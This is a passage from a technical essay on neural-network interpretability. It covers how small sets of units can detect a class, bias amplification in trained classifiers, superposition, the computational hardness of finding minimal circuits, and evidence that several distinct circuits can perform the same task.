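The version without correlation also follows from a proof in Leino and colleagues' paper on bias amplification. The table gives the balanced accuracy for δ = 0.5.

| Units | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 69% | 68% |
| 16 | 84% | 78% |
| 41 | 95% | 82% |
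| 64 | 98% | 84% |
| 256 | over 99.9% | 86% |
| no limit | 100% | 87% |

With even a slight correlation, extra units soon stop helping, because $d^2$ can never exceed $\delta^2/\rho$, which is 5 here.

In a hypothetical layer of 4,096 units that all have δ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.05, every unit contributes equally, so the code for pelicans is as distributed as it could be. Any 41 of these units reach 82 percent accuracy, compared with 87 percent for the whole layer. A small set can therefore be sufficient even when the class is not localised at all. Finding such a set shows that the code does not need every unit, but every unit may still contribute to it. The success of random subsets in some networks, described earlier, suggests that real layers can come fairly close to this even distribution.

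High precision on a rare class is harder to explain this way. A detector that finds 40 of the 50 pelicans in the ImageNet validation set with only ten false alarms needs a separation of about 4.4. That takes 77 uncorrelated units with δ = 0.5, and if the units have a correlation of 0.05, no number of them is enough. For 41 units to be enough, δ must be around 0.68 even if their noise is uncorrelated. High precision on all thousand classes is therefore much stronger evidence than high balanced accuracy that the chosen units are special.

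The formula assumes that units are interchangeable, but real units differ. This can help, because a unit that can't identify the category by itself can still cancel noise it shares with a unit that can. Suppose one unit has δ = 0.5, and another doesn't respond to pelicans but has a noise correlation of 0.8 with the first. Subtracting 0.8 times the second from the first reduces the noise to 0.6 of its former size and raises the separation from 0.5 to 0.83.

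### How part of a layer can beat the whole

Adding units can lower a classifier's accuracy if its weights are wrong, but not if they are ideal, since ideal weights can be zero for useless units. Suppose one unit separates the classes by 2 standard deviations and 99 others by only 0.1 each, all with independent noise. The good unit alone gives 84 percent accuracy. All hundred give 87 percent with ideal weights, but only 72 percent if training gives every unit the same weight. Removing the 99 weak units from the equally weighted classifier would raise its accuracy by 12 points.

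The weak features described earlier, which gradient descent overweights, do similar damage. Leino and colleagues measured it as bias amplification, or how much more often a classifier predicts class 1 than class 1 occurs. In their artificial data, the strong feature for each class had a variance of 1. The 1,000 weak features had a variance of 3, with a mean of 0 in class 0 and 1 in class 1. The trained classifier predicted class 1 about 74 percent of the time, whereas an ideal classifier would show no bias and predict it 50 percent of the time.

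The bias grew with the number of weak features. It was the same for two loss functions when gradient descent minimised them, and much weaker or absent when other algorithms did. The bias therefore seems to depend more on the training algorithm than on the loss function.

To correct the bias, they selected features by influence, as for a class expert, and chose the α and β that gave the least bias without adding errors on the training data. The first two rows of the table are for deep networks, and the others are for simple linear classifiers. All figures are percentages.

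| Data | Bias before | Bias after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces labelled "attractive") | 7.7 | 0.2 | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| CIFAR-10, birds and frogs | 1.8 | 0.4 | 93.0 | 94.0 |
| Prostate | 47.3 | 10.0 | 52.7 | 90.2 |
| Smokers | 47.4 | 8.0 | 50.0 | 59.0 |
| Colon | 23.1 | 22.6 | 58.5 | 58.7 |
| PC/Mac | 1.6 | 1.4 | 89.0 | 88.0 |
| Artificial data | 24.1 | 23.6 | 74.9 | 74.8 |

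On CelebA, the bias fell by 97 percent (the paper's text gives 95 percent in one place and 98 in another). Accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, so one kind of error mostly replaced the other.

The method hardly worked on the artificial data that illustrated the theory. The weak features in that data are useful together. Each has δ = 0.58, so by the formula above the thousand have a combined separation of about 18, and an ideal classifier using them would almost never be wrong. The two strong features alone would give 76 percent accuracy. The selection rule may explain the failure. It forbids removing a feature if that adds training errors, and a classifier with about a thousand weights can fit a small training set almost perfectly, after which nearly any removal adds errors.

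The prostate result is the most dramatic, but the original classifier put about 98 percent of cases in one class. Moving its threshold might have produced much of the same gain, and the paper doesn't report that control. The same doubt applies to the recall gains in the 2018 experiment on VGG16.

Those gains could also arise because VGG16 gives too much weight to many units that each slightly favour some other class. These units would lower the pelican output, so a mask that removes them would raise it. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on a thousand-class network.

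However, even the most accurate classifier can have low recall. Leino and colleagues also prove that when the evidence is weak, even an ideal classifier predicts the less common class less often than it occurs, and that correcting this lowers its accuracy. For example, if a class makes up one image in a thousand and the separation is 4, the detector with the fewest total errors finds only 61 percent of the class's members.

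### Superposition

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units, so the features must share units. A feature here is any property of the input that the layer represents, such as a long beak or open water. The table shows how two units can represent three features if activations can be negative.

| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
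| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The next layer scores each feature by multiplying the two activations by the numbers in that feature's row and adding the results. When B is present, its score is 1, clearly higher than the −0.5 that A and C each receive.

If we keep only unit 2, B scores 0.75 when B is present, 0 when A is present and −0.75 when C is present, so this unit alone detects B perfectly. It is also necessary, because without it B and C both score 0.25 whichever of them is present. The same is true of unit 2 for C. A unit can therefore be both sufficient and necessary for detecting a category without being specific to it.

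The small detector also fails when B and C are present together, although the full layer still detects both. Their activations add up to −1 and 0, so unit 2 outputs zero and misses both features, while the full layer gives each a positive score of 0.5. A test without images containing both B and C would not reveal this failure.

The same arithmetic applies to large layers. Suppose each feature adds its own random pattern of +1s and −1s across all 4,096 units. In any one unit, the pelican feature changes the activation by 1, and each other feature that is present adds noise of the same size. With $m$ other features present, the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{m}$, so

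$$\delta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}$$

and the noise in different units is uncorrelated. With four other features present, δ is 0.5, and the middle column of the accuracy table applies. Any 64 units can then detect pelicans with 98 percent balanced accuracy, although every unit works for every feature. With sixteen other features present, it would take 256 units to do as well, so a set that is sufficient on simple images may be too small for crowded ones.

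In a layer like this, any set of units chosen for one class also carries information about others. Removing a set chosen for pelicans, for example, also damages the classification of herons and boats. The ablation results show that real layers are less uniform, but even there the average filter was among the most important for several scenes.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* suggests that how exclusive a set looks to one task depends partly on the choice of unit. It extracts circuits, the parts of a model that cause a behaviour, for six tasks in five language models. When the parts were attention heads and whole feed-forward networks, removing one task's circuit lowered accuracy on another task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. Circuits of single neurons were more specific to their task and overlapped only between closely related tasks. But they were much less consistent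 within a task, which makes it harder to call any one of them the set for that task.

### Searching for the smallest set

Finding the best 40 of 4,096 units is hard because some units' contributions depend on which others are chosen, as with the noise-cancelling unit above. If every unit contributed a fixed amount regardless of the others, the best 40 would be the 40 with the largest contributions, and the search would be easy despite the roughly $10^{96}$ possible sets.

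Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that it is NP-hard to find the smallest part of a network that, kept alone, gives the same output as the whole network on a given input. A method that solved every case of this problem quickly would also quickly solve a large family of other difficult problems, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Many of the variants they studied remain hard even when an approximate answer will do.

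Their circuits can take units from every layer, whereas a class expert restricts only one. But choosing units within a single layer can be just as hard. Their proof starts from the clique problem, which asks whether a group of people contains $k$ who all know one another, and we can turn that problem into a network with a one-layer mask:

1. The first layer has one unit per person, and all of these units are on.
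2. The second layer has one unit for each pair of people who know each other. It is on only if both of their units are on.
3. The output is "yes" if at least $k(k-1)/2$ pair units are on.

If we keep only $k$ units in the first layer, the output can stay "yes" only if the $k$ people they represent all know one another. A method that always finds the smallest sufficient set in that layer could therefore solve the clique problem.

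These are worst-case results, proved using networks built to be difficult, and trained networks may be far easier. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a single-author preprint, provides some evidence for this. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of groups of 12 neurons in three small language models. The models answered two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* where the first step is to identify the main character, Simba, and the final answer is Scar. Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from the first-step question and measured how far the model's preference moved from "Scar" toward "Simba".

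The summed effects of individual neurons accounted for 84 to 90 percent of the variation among subsets, depending on the model. A subset's effect tended to be somewhat smaller than the sum of its neurons' effects, but pairs with a large interaction were rare. If layers in image classifiers behave similarly, ranking units one at a time should give sets close to the best. However, the subsets consisted of neurons selected for their effect, and neurons in larger sets might interact more.

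Adolfi and colleagues also describe an easier goal, a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which is sufficient and contains at least one unit that it can't lose. If an experimenter switched off the layer's units one after another, the network would work at the start and fail at the end, so at some point removing one more unit would make it fail. The experimenter can find such a point among 4,096 units in 12 tests by testing the midpoint and then repeatedly halving the remaining stretch. But the resulting set might still contain thousands of units that it doesn't need.

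*The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2020) proves that finding the vital neurons in a biological circuit, those that a behaviour depends on, is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-hard ones and probably harder. The proof relies on the fact that even simulating such a circuit is PSPACE-hard. The result does not carry over to image classifiers, which are easy to simulate because their activations pass through the layers once.

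### Several sets for one behaviour

Even a perfect search might not find a unique best set. The imaginary layer of 4,096 equal units contains 99 non-overlapping groups of 41, all equally good.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to test every possible circuit, meaning a selection of units and connections. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly.

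This result is weaker for sets of units than it sounds. Two hidden layers of three units each allow only 49 combinations in which each layer keeps at least one unit, so many of the 85 circuits must contain the same units and differ only in their connections. Counting the distinct sets of units within one layer would test more directly whether a class expert is unique.

Méloux and colleagues counted explanations, each consisting of a circuit and one consistent way of reading its units as logic gates. The median number rose from 38 in networks with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. The median fell when they trained the network to compute several functions at once, at least for up to four functions. A classifier with a thousand classes might therefore have fewer alternatives per class than its size suggests, though nobody can count them by this method.

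They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and listed the circuits in its last few layers, which had only three units each. They found 3,209 valid circuits, again far more than the number of possible sets of units, which is 343 for three layers of three units.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. That seems right for someone who only wants a pelican detector, but it is less convincing for someone who wants to remove a class from the network, because another set of units might still classify it. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would solve the problem, since it seems arbitrary to dismiss a completely different explanation because it has one more unit.

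Another reply is that toy networks may not resemble real ones, and they accept that this is possible. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) answer it in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* with results from GPT-2. Using the sentences about Mary and John described earlier, they searched for small sets of connections between the model's components. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

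| Selection | Connections | Share of all connections | Accuracy when kept alone | Accuracy when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,158 | 3.56% | 100% | 46.2% |
| Second | 1,289 | 3.97% | 100% | 45.8% |

Random guessing between the two names would be right 50 percent of the time. The selections share only 96 connections, or 4.1 percent of the connections that appear in either. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46.

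By the usual tests, each selection is both sufficient and necessary. This looks contradictory, because removing the first selection leaves more than nine tenths of the second in place. The second selection works perfectly alone, but no longer does when it loses the 96 connections it shares with the first and gains about 30,000 others. Either the shared connections are crucial or the additional ones interfere. Interference is quite possible, since adding units that support a class ruined some detectors in the 2018 experiment.

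This complicates the ablation results for scenes. The collapse on ski resorts without the top twenty filters shows only that the other 492 together are not sufficient. A smaller set among them might still substitute for the top twenty if the rest were off.

Chen and colleagues also found a selection of just three connections that performs the task. None of the three was indispensable, because the search still found good selections when it excluded any one of them. They argue that such alternatives exist side by side in normal operation and are not backups that become active after damage. The evidence for this is indirect, since each selection ran with every other connection set to zero. The search also trains its masks on the task itself, so some selections may work in ways that the intact model never does. Chen and colleagues also prove that superposition naturally produces alternatives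 with little overlap, under assumptions they consider mild.

Yavuz tested groups of 12 neurons by overwriting them. Overwriting the whole group changed the preferred answer for 28 combinations of model and question, and in 17 of them, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. Such alternatives were common when the model had only a slight preference for the right answer (13 of 15 cases) and less common when it was confident (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the cutoff between slight and confident after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation. The test also doesn't show that either subset would be sufficient if only its neurons were kept, and the neurons in a subset may come from different layers.

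*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares this redundancy to what biologists call degeneracy, in which different structures perform the same function. It also cites evidence that models sometimes run several algorithms in parallel for the same task.

None of these studies tests different sets of units within one layer of an image classifier. A simple test would be to find a 41-unit expert for pelicans, exclude those units, rank the remaining 4,055 again and look for a second expert. The number of separate experts found by repeating this would show how redundant the layer is. If there were no second expert, there would be a much stronger case for calling the first set the "essence" of the class.
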